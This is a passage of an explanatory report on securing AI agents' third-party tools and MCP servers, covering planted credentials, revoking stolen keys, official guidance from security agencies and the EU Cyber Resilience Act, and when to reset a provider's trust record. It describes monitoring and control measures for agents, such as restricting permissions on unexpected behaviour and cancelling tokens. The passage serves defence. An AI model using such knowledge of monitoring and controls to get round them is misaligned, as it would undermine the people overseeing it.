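Planted credentials, like the ones Dragos sent to model hosts, can reveal some thefts but don't prevent any by themselves. The office could give each provider a different fake key that opens nothing of value.

Once the office knows about a theft, it needs to act quickly, because stolen keys can keep working until someone cancels them, as many did after the Nx attack. A list of every tool, its version and the keys it holds would make it easier to cancel the right key, which Cline failed to do. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of MCP tools with their versions and patches. The office should also practise cancelling a tool's access and then check that the old keys no longer work.

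Some of this can be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Tomašev and colleagues would also cancel an agent's active tokens if its reputation suddenly fell. They also warn that a customer might report false failures to damage a competitor's agent, which could trigger such a cancellation. A brief suspension followed by a human review would limit the harm from both a real attack and a false report.

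### What official guidance asks

Most official guidance is close to the middle view. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to check that outside components are up to date and come from trusted sources, and to restrict agents to a regularly verified list of approved tools and versions. Even when tools pass these checks, the agencies say never to grant agents unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the office shouldn't let its assistant handle confidential contracts.

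An organisation can use its experience with an agent to give it more independence in stages, and can withdraw that independence after failures. But this depends on continuously evaluating the agent in use, which gives the organisation better evidence than a provider's old test results.

In its advice on MCP, the NSA notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, and says organisations that audit code should apply their strictest review to MCP servers. It also recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle and scanning the network for unapproved servers.

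On its supply-chain page, OWASP asks organisations to keep risk profiles of their vendors, obtain signed attestations from suppliers and review the security maturity of open-source maintainers. *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), also from OWASP, combines least privilege and isolation with human oversight and a process for approving servers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has offered less on agents so far. NIST plans to use its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies must now call "super intelligence". As of 20 October 2026, single agents and groups of agents were still only proposed use cases. According to National Law Review, NIST's separate Cyber AI Profile extends supply-chain checks to where data came from and whether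 anyone has altered it.

Organisations that wrote to NIST about agent security wanted tighter limits and better evidence. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists their most common requests, including least privilege, credentials restricted to particular uses, monitoring with a way to undo actions, and standardised evaluations.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and its Article 13, reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free software, don't compromise their products' security. If the office's assistant counts as a product under the Act, this duty would fall on the company that sells it, not on the office as a customer.

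The Act's introductory text on EUR-Lex suggests four checks, depending on the risk:

- whether the component's manufacturer has shown that it meets the Act's requirements
- whether the component receives regular security updates, judged by its update history
- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests

The second check is useful because fixing flaws counts in a provider's favour. A component with no updates and no reported flaws would give the manufacturer little evidence that anyone was maintaining it, even though it might look clean. Small open-source projects may also be able to build a record through voluntary programmes that assess whether their software meets the Act's requirements. Springlex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) sets out the European Commission's power to create these programmes.

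Providers also have less freedom to stay silent about failures. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe security incident has occurred. A full notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for an incident. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says the full technical rules for products follow in December 2027.

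These reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so customers may not see them. They could still make records more reliable if authorities later published each provider's history, because customers would no longer have to rely only on what the provider chose to reveal.

### When a record should start again

The EU Act's rules on software updates offer a model for deciding when old evidence no longer applies. An update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, or if it raises the security risk. The product may then need a new assessment. A fix that only lowers the risk doesn't count, and adding a language or a set of icons usually doesn't either. If an office reset the record after every release, it would penalise providers for fixing flaws promptly.

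The Act's rule relies on the manufacturer to describe its changes honestly, so the office should also watch for events that make the old record misleading.

| Event | Evidence that still counts | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New owner | Tests of the exact version the office has pinned | Who controls releases, and how the new owner makes money from the tool |
| New model or major version | How the provider handled past incidents | How the new version behaves under attack |
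| New hosting | Tests of code that hasn't changed | Who receives the data, and how the host protects it |
| Badly handled incident | Independent tests of parts the incident didn't affect | Whether the provider found the cause, replaced its keys and told customers |

The office can reset a record without removing the tool. It could pause automatic updates and limit the tool to the access it would give a new one, then restore access as new evidence arrives. The office should also repeat the attack tests when it changes its own model.

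Users often don't hear about these events. The office's contract with a paid provider could require notice of a sale or a change of host. The office has no such contract for a free tool, so it would have to check the publisher's name and the tool's connections before each update.

An incident alone shouldn't erase a provider's good record. A provider that finds a break-in within hours, warns its customers and replaces the right keys has shown that it can handle one, and punishing it would encourage others to keep quiet about theirs. A slow or misleading response should count against the provider. If the office learns that a provider hid an incident, it should also discount the earlier years with no reported incidents, since the provider may have hidden others.
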